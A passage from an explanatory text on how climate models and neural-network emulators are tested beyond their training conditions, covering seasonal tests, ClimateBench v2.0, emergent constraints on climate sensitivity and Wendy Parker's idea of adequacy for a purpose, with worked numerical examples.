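The researchers also removed strong storms in a single ocean region, such as the North Atlantic, from the training data. The resulting network had some skill with category 5 storms in that region, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This resembles a successful proxy-basin test and suggests that a network may handle an event that is new to one place if the training data contain similar events in another. For a storm stronger than any on record, however, the training data contain no similar events from any region.

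### Using summer to test a model trained on winter

Climate emulators are networks that imitate slow climate simulations, or parts of them, at much lower cost. Most of their builders test them only on data resembling the training data, although people want to use them for a climate that will be different. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose a cheap alternative: train a network on one season and test it on another. Conservation of energy and the other physical laws are the same in January and July, so a network that has learned relationships based on them should still work. (Climate scientists already use the seasonal cycle to narrow predictions of future warming, in what they call emergent constraints.)

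They first measured how far the climate has already moved, using a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2025. For two groups of data, such as two decades, they calculated

Energy distance = 2 × (average gap between the groups) − (average gap within group 1) − (average gap within group 2)

Suppose that two winter months have temperatures of 0 and 2 °C, and two summer months have 10 and 12 °C. The average gap between a winter month and a summer month is 10 °C. The average gap within each season is 1 °C, counting the zero gap between a month and itself. The energy distance is twice the between-season average minus the two within-season averages, or 20 − 1 − 1 = 18. Two identical groups would have a distance of zero. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues applied the formula to temperature, rainfall, water vapour and air pressure patterns together, and found that the evidence of a difference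 from 1979–1988 grew stronger in each later period.

Next they checked whether success across seasons goes with success across decades. They generated 200 network designs at random, varying such things as the number and size of the layers. Each network had to predict a month's rainfall at one place from the temperature, water vapour and air pressure pattern there. They trained every design twice from scratch:

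- on the cooler season of every year, with the warmer season as the test
- on all months from 1979 to 1988, with all months from 2019 to 2025 as the test

They discarded the designs that had fitted their training data worst. Among the rest, designs with smaller errors in the seasonal test also tended to have smaller errors in 2019–2025. The correlation was statistically significant in three of the four regions they studied.

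This evidence is useful because the later test used real climate change. It supports a method of choosing between designs, but does not guarantee that even the best design will be accurate enough. The researchers found that the correlation became unreliable where climate change had affected all the designs about equally. They suggest checking for this in advance by comparing errors on the training and test data, but this requires errors from the later climate, which nobody has for 2050.

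They then applied the seasonal test to networks that serve as parametrisations inside a larger climate model. Five of the seven designs were leading entries in a public competition. The researchers trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other seasons. Since some seasons are harder to predict than others, they used a ratio:

Relative error = error of a network trained on another season / error of the same design trained on the test season

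If a winter-trained network has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 4, the relative error is 1.5. For all seven designs, relative error tended to be higher when the two seasons were further apart in energy distance. The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.54, so distance accounted for only about 12% to 29% of the variation in relative error.

The experiment by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues shows that these emulator designs, when trained on one season's data, do not learn relationships that carry over reliably. It does not quite support their broader conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work beyond its training data. A network trained only on summer data has had almost no examples of snow, whereas an emulator intended for real use would be trained on the whole year. The experiment does not test how badly a network trained on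 all four seasons would do in a warmer climate.

### A gain in robustness that did not improve accuracy

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tried to build a more robust network for one task, predicting the sunlight absorbed by the ground and the heat radiation coming down from the sky. They started with a small physical model with 38 adjustable settings. It used separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies and blended the results according to how cloudy it was. Its accuracy changed less between seasons than any network's, but it was the least accurate model in the season used for tuning.

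They then kept this structure and replaced the formulas with four small networks, one for each combination of clear or cloudy sky and sunlight or heat. Each network received only the inputs that physics suggests are relevant. The heat network for clear skies, for instance, did not receive the sun's height in the sky. These networks lost less accuracy in other seasons than ordinary ones did, and were much more accurate than the physical model in the season they had trained on. Both results held whichever season the researchers used for training.

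The paper's abstract describes this as a substantial improvement in performance outside the training conditions. But according to an appendix, an ordinary network remained more accurate than the more robust models in every season tested. Suppose an ordinary network's error rises from 2 to 4 when the season changes, while a divided network's error rises from 3.5 to 4.5. The divided network is more robust, but the ordinary one is still the better choice for predicting the new season. If the errors kept growing at those rates, the divided network would eventually become more accurate. The seasonal tests did not reach that point, and they covered only radiation at the surface.

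### ClimateBench v2.0

Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) combine several of these tests in *ClimateBench v2.0*, a public benchmark for physical models, neural networks and mixtures of the two. They want to predict how temperature and rainfall in each region will differ in 2050 from their 1995–2014 averages.

A model must first pass basic physical checks. If nothing disturbs the simulated climate, for example, its energy balance must stay within 0.5 watts per square metre of zero. The cooling effect of aerosols must lie between −2.0 and −0.5 watts per square metre, which helps catch models that match past warming through compensating errors.

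The benchmark then scores the model on observations made since 2015, which developers may not use for training or tuning. Nearly a third of global warming to date has happened in that period. Most existing physical models were finished using earlier data, so the newer observations test them independently. These models are also still in use, unlike the old ones that Hausfather and colleagues tested.

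Watson-Parris and colleagues estimated how much the recent data could improve predictions for 2050 by treating one simulation from a Norwegian climate model as the real world. They fitted a much simpler model to the simulated global temperatures, treating both climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling as uncertain. Many combinations of the two were consistent with temperatures up to 2014. Adding 2015 to 2025 roughly halved the variance of the prediction for 2050, which reduces its standard error by about 30%. The gain may be smaller in reality, particularly for regional rainfall, since the calculation used a single simulated world and only global averages.

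Existing models had mixed results on the new observations. Some models warmed too fast, and all the models underestimated by about half the increase in the Earth's energy imbalance that satellites measured between 2015 and 2024. The simulations left out the switch to cleaner shipping fuel in 2020 and the Hunga Tonga eruption of 2022, so some errors since 2015 may come from the inputs rather than the models' physics.

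To test models under conditions further from the present, the benchmark requires a simulation of the last ice age. Developers can add two other periods, about 6,000 and 127,000 years ago. In the more recent period, changes in the Earth's orbit brought much more summer rain to the Sahara, and several generations of climate models have underestimated this increase.

The benchmark also includes "perfect-model tests" for neural networks. Developers train a network on a physical model's simulation of the past, then use it to predict the same model's simulation of the future. They can check the prediction immediately because the simulation of the future already exists. The test on CESM2 is required, and developers may add two models with much lower climate sensitivities. A network that always predicted the same amount of warming would fail at least one of the three tests. But all three futures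 are simulated, so the tests would omit any process missing from all three models.

The rules depend partly on trust, because the observations are public and developers declare that they have not used them. Watson-Parris and colleagues plan to add new observations every year, which nobody can have used in advance. Like Klemeš forty years earlier, they regard good results as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection.

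### How near the test must be to the prediction

A successful test supports predictions about similar conditions, but how similar two sets of conditions are depends on which quantities are compared. In the seasonal experiments, winter-trained networks predicted heat radiation from the sky better in spring than in autumn, even though spring was further from winter as measured by energy distance. That radiation depends mainly on the temperature and humidity of the air, and spring was closer to winter in those two quantities. A modeller therefore has to know which quantities matter for the prediction in order to judge how similar the conditions are.

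How long the conditions last can matter as much as how extreme they are. The Australian records used for tuning contained dry years, but not as many in a row as the Millennium Drought, and in about half the catchments a short dry spell was a poor guide to a long one. If a model did well in the Millennium Drought, that is some reason to trust it for another drought of similar length and severity, but less reason to trust it for a permanent loss of rain, because groundwater might go on falling for decades.

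Each available test of a prediction about 2050 resembles the conditions expected then in only some respects. In many places, temperatures change far more between winter and summer than they will because of global warming, but carbon dioxide hardly changes, so the seasonal test is little help in judging whether an emulator calculates the effect of carbon dioxide correctly. Since 2015, carbon dioxide has risen, and air pollution has fallen in some regions, but the warming over that period is small. The temperature change in the ice age was as large as the biggest projected for this century, but it was a cooling, and there were vast ice sheets.

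A model that passes both the recent test and the ice-age test has better support than one that passes either alone, because a wrong model would usually need different mistakes to pass each test. The errors in those tests also give a rough minimum for the forecast's uncertainty. If a river model's estimates were 10% too high in a moderate drought, a planner should allow for at least that much error in a severe one. Assuming that the error grows linearly with the drought's severity could still be far too optimistic, since similar droughts in Australia produced average errors of under 10% in some catchments and 93% in others.

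## Using present-day measurements to narrow predictions of future climate

Researchers can compare a climate model with thousands of measurements of today's climate, and most models match some well and others badly. They often can't tell which measurements matter for a given prediction. For example, a model that simulates too much rain over Peru may still accurately predict how much the world will warm.

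Since about 2006, many climate scientists have looked for an answer in the disagreements between models. Suppose that models in which some present quantity is large also tend to predict a large future change. Measuring that quantity in the real world then gives some information about the real change. The review *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) covers this approach, which takes its name from the fact that the relationship emerges only when many models are compared. (The seasonal test for climate emulators is a relative of it.)

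### From a scatter of models to a prediction

Researchers run many climate models under the same conditions and record a measurable present-day quantity x and a future response y from each. They plot one point per model and fit a straight line, y = a + bx. Then they measure x in the real world and use the line to predict y.

The prediction has two main sources of error. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, give a standard formula for the first, the error from the line:

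Variance from the line = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

M is the number of models, xₘ is the value of x in each model and x̄ is their average. The scatter of the models around the line, s², is the sum of their squared distances from it divided by M − 2. The 1 in the brackets allows for the real climate lying off the line, as the models do. The other two terms allow for errors in the line, which matter more when the measured x is far from x̄. The second source is the error in measuring x, which adds roughly b² times the variance of the measurement.

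Here are five imaginary models:

| Model | Present quantity, x | Future warming, y (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 |

The best-fitting line is y = 1.5 + 0.5x, which accounts for 86% of the variation in warming (r² = 0.86). If x is measured as 4 in the real world, with a standard error of 0.5, the predicted warming is 3.5 °C. The scatter about the line, s², is 0.13, so the variance from the line is 0.13 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.17. Measurement error adds 0.06, which brings the prediction's standard error to 0.49 °C. Without the measurement, the best prediction would be the models' average of 3.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.85 °C.

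This calculation assumes that the real climate is like one more model drawn from the same collection. We can't use the models to test this assumption. Williamson and Sansom's *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* argues that such studies rest on unrealistic statistical assumptions and understate uncertainty.

### Spring snow

When warming melts snow, the darker ground beneath absorbs more sunlight and warms further. *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (Hall and Qu, 2006) found that the strength of this feedback varied by a factor of three across 17 climate models. The models gave fairly similar values for how much a darker surface changes the sunlight that the whole planet reflects, but different values for how much the surface darkens for each degree of warming.

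Something similar happens each spring between April and May, when the northern continents warm, the snow retreats and the ground darkens. For each climate model, Hall and Qu divided the change in the land's reflectivity over this period by the change in temperature. They calculated the same ratio for the change between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. The two ratios were strongly correlated across the models, with an r² of 0.92.

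The slope of the line was also close to one. If a model's land loses 1% of its reflectivity per degree in spring, it loses about 1% per degree under long-term warming too. The seasonal figure therefore gives the size of the future response as well as the ranking of the models. Hall and Qu argue that this is because snow adjusts to temperature so quickly that it matters little whether the warming takes a month or a century.

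Hall and Qu compared the models with nearly 20 years of satellite observations. The feedback was very close to the observed range in three models, too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The satellites measured reflectivity at a single visible wavelength, and converting this to a value for all sunlight could introduce errors. But the weakest models would be right only if the satellite figure were twice the true value. They also found a likely cause, the reflectivity that modellers had assigned to deep snow.

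Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, repeated the test on newer models and found the snow relationship just as strong. A similar relationship for sea ice held but was slightly weaker. However, the models' seasonal values were about as spread out as before because a few models still simulated snow and ice poorly.

This success concerns a fairly small part of global warming. Thackeray and colleagues estimated the feedback from northern snow and sea ice at 0.25 ± 0.05 watts per square metre per degree. If climate sensitivity is 3 °C, changing the feedback by 0.05 changes the sensitivity by only about 0.1 °C. Snow matters more locally, and Hall and Qu noted that it may account for nearly half of the simulated warming in large parts of the northern continents.

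### Constraints on climate sensitivity

Many researchers have tried to do the same for climate sensitivity as a whole. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 of the resulting constraints. They split each model's sensitivity into contributions from clouds, water vapour, snow and ice, and other factors, then checked whether each constraint's correlation with sensitivity came from the proposed process. If a measure of low cloud predicts sensitivity mainly through sea ice, for example, the original explanation is probably wrong.

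Caldwell and colleagues examined 19 present-day measurements that had been proposed as predictors of future climate. For four of them, the proposed explanation of why the measurement would predict future climate held up. They cast doubt on six others, and six more had no testable explanation.

Five of the constraints could be tested on models built after they were published, and only one passed. One that failed used the difference between summer and winter temperatures. Its correlation with sensitivity was +0.4 in an early set of models, −0.36 in a later set and +0.35 in the one after that. Researchers had found two others by searching a map of atmospheric humidity for the regions where it correlated most strongly with sensitivity, and those correlations almost disappeared in the newer models. The constraint that passed, which Volodin proposed in 2008, compares cloud cover in the tropics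 with cloud cover further south.

Schlund and colleagues then tested 11 constraints on CMIP6, the sixth generation of models, which nobody had used to find any of the constraints. The table gives six of the results, with 66% ranges for the estimated sensitivity.

| Present quantity | r², older models | r², CMIP6 | Estimate, older models (°C) | Estimate, CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of tropical cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 1.1 |
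| Tropical cloud cover compared with cloud further south | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 1.0 |
| Excess rain over the south-east Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| Size and persistence of yearly temperature swings | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.1 |
| Large-scale mixing of air low in the tropical atmosphere | 0.28 | 0.03 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| Seasonal response of low ocean cloud to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 0.7 |

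The relationship weakened for 10 of the 11 constraints, and the estimated ranges widened by 51% on average. When r² is close to zero, the line is nearly flat and the method returns little more than the average and spread of the models, which is why several of the CMIP6 estimates are so similar.

The last row is the exception. Schlund and colleagues found an r² of 0.38 in the older models used in the original study. Adding 11 more models of the same generation reduced it to 0.05, yet it was 0.62 in CMIP6. Even the CMIP6 result deserves some suspicion, because r² depends so much on the choice of models.

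Passing Caldwell and colleagues' check did not guarantee success either. Lewis (2018), in a blog post, lists this constraint and the one based on large-scale mixing among the four that Caldwell and colleagues found credible. The mixing constraint later lost nearly all its predictive power.

### Why the relationships weakened

Some published constraints are probably coincidences, because climate models produce so many quantities that a few will correlate with the models' sensitivity by chance. If a researcher tries five unrelated quantities, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Researchers also tend to publish only the correlations that worked, so nobody knows how many they tried before finding a published constraint.

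Shared code makes chance correlations more likely. Research centres copy parts of each other's models, and Caldwell and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter to a half of the fifth-generation models examined were effectively duplicates. If 25 models are independent, a correlation of 0.5 or stronger between some quantity and climate sensitivity would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but if they amount to only 13 independent models, it would arise about 8% of the time.

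With so few models, small decisions can also change the result. Caldwell and colleagues planned to leave out models that failed a technical check, but then kept them. The change hardly affected 17 of the 19 constraints, but one correlation fell in strength from 0.63 to 0.29, and another, which they later judged credible, rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

In the older models, most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity came from low clouds over subtropical oceans, so a measurement related to those clouds could predict a model's sensitivity fairly well. But some of the newer models, known as CMIP6, are highly sensitive because of clouds over the Southern Ocean. Lutsko (2020), in *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?*, looked for places where the response of clouds to local temperature was correlated with a model's global sensitivity. The older models had several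 such places, the clearest of them near Hawaii, but the CMIP6 models had hardly any.

Suppose a sixth model is added to the imaginary example, with an x of 2 but a warming of 5.0 °C because of a process unrelated to x. This one addition lowers the r² from 0.86 to 0.16 and changes the prediction for a measured x of 4 from 3.5 ± 0.5 °C to 3.7 ± 1.3 °C.

If a correlation arose by chance, it was never informative. But if it failed because of the Southern Ocean, the measurement may still be a good guide to subtropical clouds, and the mistake was to assume that those clouds alone determined climate sensitivity. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating such relationships as constraints on the process they concern, not on climate sensitivity.

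### One constraint, assumption by assumption

The constraint based on yearly temperature swings, which Cox and colleagues published in 2018, has an unusually explicit theory behind it. It starts from an equation for the Earth's temperature:

C × dT/dt = Q − λT

T is how far the temperature is from normal, C is the heat capacity of the air and upper ocean, and Q is the random heating and cooling caused by weather. The remaining quantity, λ, is how much extra heat the Earth loses for each degree of warming. If λ is small, the Earth has to warm a lot before it balances the heat trapped by carbon dioxide, so climate sensitivity is high. Natural warm and cold spells are then also larger and last longer. Solving the equation gives

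Sensitivity = √2 × F₂ × Ψ / σ

where F₂ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide and σ is the strength of the random weather effects. Ψ is the measurable part. It is the standard deviation of yearly temperatures divided by √(−ln α), where α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. With a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and an α of 0.5, Ψ is 0.12. Using the observed temperature record, Cox and colleagues estimated the real sensitivity at 2.8 ± 0.6 °C.

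Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, investigated why this failed in CMIP6. (This is a different Williamson.) The correlation between Ψ and sensitivity was 0.66 in 15 older models and only 0.31 in 33 newer ones. They went through the assumptions in turn:

- The equation describes temperature well over periods of a few years to a few decades. It does poorly over longer periods, but more realistic equations give nearly the same relationship, so this assumption is good enough.
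- Subtracting the long-term trend leaves only random variation. This is false, because the effects of volcanic eruptions remain. It does little harm, since every model simulates the same eruptions and the more sensitive models respond more strongly to them.
- F₂ and σ are unrelated to sensitivity. This is true of F₂ in both generations. The correlation between σ and sensitivity was −0.09 in the older models but −0.58 in the newer ones.

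The last assumption failed. According to the theory, a model with half the λ and half the σ of another has twice the sensitivity but the same Ψ. In CMIP6, for unknown reasons, the more sensitive models tended to have weaker random effects, which hid much of the difference in sensitivity that Ψ was supposed to detect.

Dividing Ψ by σ restored a strong relationship in both generations of models, but some correlation was bound to appear because Williamson and colleagues calculated each model's σ from its λ, which also determines its sensitivity. Nobody can measure σ directly in the real climate, so the relationship can't yet narrow the prediction.

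Simple imitations of each model, built from the equation above, give better support for the group's diagnosis. The imitations reproduced the weak correlation in CMIP6 reasonably well when each had its own σ, but produced a much too strong correlation when all had the same σ.

### Using a simulation in place of the real climate

Researchers can test a constraint without waiting until 2050 by using a simulation in place of the real world. ClimateBench tests neural networks this way.

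In *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024) tested ways of using present-day measurements to narrow climate predictions. They took 125 simulations from CMIP6, removed the models' names and hid everything after 2014. Five research groups then treated each simulation as real observations and used it to adjust older models' predictions for three regions of Europe. Some groups gave more weight to models that matched the "observations", while others scaled the predicted changes up or down. O'Reilly and colleagues then compared the adjusted predictions with the hidden climate of 2041–2060.

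The adjustments generally made predictions of summer temperature more accurate, and most of them somewhat improved predictions of winter temperature. They did not improve predictions of rainfall, and often made those for winter worse. Past changes in European rainfall are small compared with its natural variation, so they gave the methods little information. None of the methods directly used changes in the large-scale winds that bring the rain.

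Most of the methods were also overconfident about summer temperature: their errors were larger than their estimated uncertainty. This was a hard test, because 87 of the 125 simulations came from models more sensitive than any of the older ones. The problem would probably not have shown up if the stand-in had come from the same generation as the models being adjusted. For temperature, combining all five methods worked about as well as using the best one alone.

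This test, like ClimateBench's, can't detect an error that the stand-ins share with the models being adjusted. Almost all current simulations, for example, fail to reproduce the recent lack of warming in the eastern Pacific. That pattern may be holding back feedbacks that will strengthen later. If so, a method could succeed in all 125 simulated worlds and still predict too little warming in the real one.

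### Predicting one response from another

Most of the constraints above relate a feature of the undisturbed climate to a future change. A dynamic constraint relates two changes with the same cause, such as the changes in rainfall and temperature when carbon dioxide rises. Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, work out when this is possible. Their central formula is

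Change in A at time t = ∫₀ᵗ G(s) × (change in B at time t − s) ds

G(s) is the weight given to the change in B s years earlier. Suppose rainfall rises by 2% for each degree of warming in the present decade and falls by 0.5% for each degree in the decade before. Two worlds are both 2 °C warmer now, but in the previous decade one was 1 °C warmer and the other 2 °C. Rainfall is up by 3.5% in the first and 3% in the second. A line relating rainfall to present temperature alone would predict the same rainfall for both.

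For some pairs of quantities, the calculation would also need future values of B, so no constraint is possible, however good the data. Whether this happens depends on which quantity is used to predict the other and on the period over which the data are averaged.

Ragone and Lucarini tried this on one climate model. They calculated G from 20 runs in which carbon dioxide doubled abruptly, then used it to predict what happened when carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Temperature predicted rainfall well with averages over ten years or more, but rainfall predicted temperature only with averages over about 20 years or more. Temperature also predicted the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, but the circulation's strength did not predict temperature adequately, even with averages over 50 years.

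The framework could help researchers avoid pursuing pairs that can't work. It doesn't show that a relationship found in models holds in reality, because G here comes from a single model. Applying the framework to the Earth would require assuming that the real G matches the model's.

### Why the mechanism matters

Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate*, describe three checks that Hall and others proposed in 2019 for a promising correlation: a plausible physical mechanism, evidence that the mechanism operates in the models, and success on models not used to find the correlation. Simpson and colleagues applied the last check to three constraints on winds and rainfall. The constraint that uses the present latitude of the southern jet stream to predict how far it will shift towards the pole passed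 and remained useful, but the one based on El Niño's effect on rain in California failed.

The third relationship linked large standing waves in the winds over the Pacific and North America to future changes in those winds. It also held in the newer models, but these models simulated the present-day waves better and no longer differed much in them, so measuring the waves could no longer rule out many models.

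A plausible mechanism for a constraint is fairly easy to propose. All 11 constraints that Schlund and colleagues tested had one. Volodin's constraint has kept some of its predictive power through two new generations of models, although Caldwell and colleagues thought its explanation dubious.

The argument for the snow constraint is much shorter. The same process operates in spring and under long-term warming, it works quickly, and the prediction is about that process alone. A typical cloud constraint needs two further assumptions: that clouds respond to decades of warming as they do to a warm season or year, and that one type of cloud accounts for most of the differences in sensitivity among models. The second assumption did not hold in the CMIP6 models.

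Constraints based on global warming since the 1970s avoid that assumption, because the warming reflects all the feedbacks together. Schlund and colleagues cite a test in which one such constraint on warming over the coming decades gave similar results in both generations of models. It also helps that aerosol cooling has changed fairly little since the 1970s. These constraints still depend on estimates of forcing, and on feedbacks staying much the same as warming continues.

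A correlation across climate models is calculated from the models alone, without the real climate as a data point. The main reason to expect the Earth to follow the same relationship is that the process behind it also operates on the Earth, which people can check by other means. Knowing the process also helps them see where the relationship will stop holding. The snow relationship, for instance, can't hold in a place that has become too warm for any snow to remain in April.

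## Judging a model by its purpose and not by its overall fit

Climate scientists can learn a good deal from spring snow about how snow will respond to global warming, but almost nothing about how clouds will respond. Tests of a whole model have the same limitation, since a model that matches a long list of measurements may predict some changes well and others poorly. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than seek the single verdict on its quality that people often want.

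### Adequacy for a purpose

Oreskes and her colleagues objected to calling models "validated" but were willing to call them "confirmed". Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks even "confirmed" is too strong. Modellers usually know from the start that a model is false, because they have simplified or omitted things, so it makes little sense to look for evidence that it is true. Calling a model confirmed also encourages people to trust everything it produces because some of it matched observations. In *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), Parker argued that testing narrower claims helps to prevent this "confidence creep".

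The narrower claim is that a model is adequate for a stated purpose. In Parker's main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a certain type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might want a model to predict whether the sea at certain places will rise above a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. Parker includes a climate like today's among the circumstances in this example. Using the model in a warmer climate would be a different type of use, and the claim that it is adequate there would need its own evidence.

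One accurate prediction does not show that a model is adequate in this sense. McFadden's team forecast the number of passengers on San Francisco's new railway almost exactly, but partly by luck, so the result is weak evidence of how well the same method would do for the next railway.

A false model can still be adequate for some purposes. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes a model that divides a European beech forest into squares, each of which passes through four stages of growth. When an old beech falls, sunlight may kill the beech to its north. No real forest is a grid of squares, but the model shows how patches can develop in a forest without an outside cause. It doesn't include storms, so it is useless for predicting their effects.

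The most accurate model is not always the most adequate for its purpose. Parker cites a study of water policy in the Rhine delta, where planners had five years to compare many possible policies under different future climates. A very detailed model that took months to run would have been no use to them.

A model may be adequate because all its errors are small, or because large errors reliably cancel. Parker points out that evaluators often can't say how closely each part of a model should match observations until they decide which of these reasons they are claiming. The difference matters most when the system will change.

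### One model and two purposes

Suppose rain falls in a belt around the tropics, with 1,000 millimetres a year at the centre and 100 millimetres less for each degree of latitude away from it. The real belt is centred at 10° north, but a climate model puts it at 12°. A town lies midway between them, at 11°. Global warming then moves the belt one degree north, and the model predicts this shift correctly.

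| | Centre of belt today | Town's rain today (mm) | Centre after warming | Town's rain after warming (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real climate | 10° N | 900 | 11° N | 1,000 |
| Model | 12° N | 900 | 13° N | 800 |

The model matches the town's present rainfall exactly, yet it predicts that the town will become drier when it will in fact become wetter. The same model could still be adequate for predicting global temperature to within half a degree, because a slightly misplaced belt of rain may have little effect on how much the whole planet warms.

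Hargreaves and Annan (2014), in *Can we trust climate models?*, reached a similar conclusion about real models. They found it credible that the world would warm by around 2 to 4 °C over this century, depending on emissions, and that land would warm about 50% more than the oceans. But for many regions they could not tell from the models even whether rainfall would increase or decrease over the coming decades. They note that errors in a model's physics can easily put features of the climate in the wrong place. Simulations of the last ice age similarly reproduced the broad pattern of cooling but often differed from the evidence, and from each other, in particular regions.

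### Accuracy, agreement and background knowledge

Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, give three kinds of reason to think a model is adequate for a long-term projection. The model may match observations, it may agree with other models, or background knowledge, such as established physics, may support its construction. They hold that each kind of reason can strengthen the case for adequacy, but that even all three together do not guarantee it.

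A match with observations helps only if there is some connection between what the model matched and what it predicts. Knutti reported in a lecture that, across climate models, present-day temperature had only a small correlation with future warming. An accurate map of today's temperatures is therefore a weak reason to trust a model's forecast of warming. (Emergent constraints are an attempt to find measurements with a stronger connection.)

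Agreement among models helps if each of them is more likely to be right than wrong and they do not all make the same mistakes.

Background knowledge helps if both the principles and the model's approximations to them still hold after the change. Hargreaves and Annan give the example of the Arctic, which scientists had long expected to warm more than the tropics. They could explain this largely by the loss of reflective snow and ice and by the effects of water vapour, so the prediction does not depend on trusting a complicated program. There is no comparably simple argument about rain in the imaginary town.

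Parker complains that Baumberger and colleagues say little about how to weigh these reasons against each other. Without such guidance, an evaluator can count the same evidence twice. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is adequate. The model's accuracy is twice as probable if the model is adequate as if it is not, its agreement with other models is also twice as probable, and its support from physics is five times as probable. Multiplying these gives odds of 20 to 1. But if the models agree only because their builders tuned them all to the same temperature record, the agreement adds no evidence beyond the accuracy, and the odds are 10 to 1.

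### Adequacy for a future nobody has seen

An engineer can directly test whether a model is adequate for predicting a wind farm's output tomorrow by using it for a few weeks and comparing its predictions with the actual output. For the climate of 2100, scientists have to use indirect tests and judge how far the results apply. Parker compares this to predicting how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. If the reactor is among hills and the model has succeeded only over flatter ground, that success may be weak evidence that the model is adequate for this reactor.

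Parker's question can therefore seem as impossible to answer as the one it replaced. Knowing that a model will predict the warming of 2100 to within half a degree apparently requires as much knowledge of the future as knowing that the model is true. The philosopher Joel Katzav drew this conclusion in 2014 and proposed that climate scientists stop trying to judge adequacy. They should ask only whether a model's results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out.

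Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that it is easier to show that a model is adequate for this purpose. If evaluators can't show that a model is adequate for anything they care about, that is an unfortunate limit of their knowledge, not a flaw in the approach.

This answers Katzav but does not give people all they want. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how likely each possible sea level is, and a list of levels that nobody can rule out is not much help. Parker's approach has an advantage because some purposes are much less demanding than others. A model does not have to be accurate to half a degree to predict that the world will warm more this century than last if emissions stay high, and a lot of other evidence supports the same conclusion.

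### When agreement among models is evidence

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is a good guide to the truth. Suppose that 11 models each have a 70% chance of correctly predicting whether a region will become wetter or drier, and that they err independently. The majority will then be right 92% of the time. If each model has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 25% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single model.

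Climate models do not make their mistakes independently, since modelling centres copy code from each other and some enter several versions of the same model. They also use similar approximations even where they write their own code. Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, note that errors from shared components or shared tuning methods can remain in the average of all the models. A formula for the typical error of an average shows how much this matters:

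Error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ is the typical error of one model, n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If σ is 1 °C, the average of 50 independent models has an error of only 0.14 °C. With a correlation of 0.25, the error is 0.51 °C, and using 500 models would reduce it only to 0.50 °C. Even with a correlation of just 0.065, averaging 50 models reduces the error only as much as averaging about 12 independent ones. In *Climate Science* (2024), Parker cites estimates that real collections of models are equivalent to perhaps a dozen independent ones.

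Parker shows that agreement can still be informative. Suppose that 12 independent models are used to answer the same question and at least 11 of them agree. The chance of this is 66% if each model is right nine times out of ten, but only 0.6% if each is right half the time. Near-unanimous answers to many similar questions would be strong evidence that the models' answers are not random. But the chance is also 66% if each model is *wrong* nine times out of ten. Their agreement can't show whether they are reliably right or reliably wrong, so we need some other reason to rule out a shared mistake.

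Philosophers disagree about how easily we can do that. Corey Dethier thinks it is reasonable to assume that climate models are right more often than not on yes-or-no questions unless there is specific evidence against it. The models contain accepted physics, and modellers check them so thoroughly that a systematic failure would probably have come to light. This argument is persuasive for global warming but less so for a question with a close answer, such as whether a small change in rainfall will exceed natural variation, because a slight bias in many of the models could make most of them wrong. Parker also observes that models mostly agree strongly on questions that scientists could already answer with confidence.

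Hargreaves and Annan ask why nobody has built a model that matches the present climate but behaves very differently from existing models in the future. They suggest that either any plausible model would give much the same answer, or researchers have not tried hard enough to build a different one. They favour the first explanation, since a scientist who produced a successful rival would become famous. But they concede that convenience and social pressure may have made the models too similar, and that nobody has found a good way to tell whether this has happened.

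### The models that warmed too much

In its 2013 report, the IPCC usually weighted every model equally. Scientists fitted a bell curve to the latest models' projections and took the range that contained the middle 90%. To allow for the models' limitations, they said only that the real change was "likely" to be in this range, meaning a chance of at least 66%.

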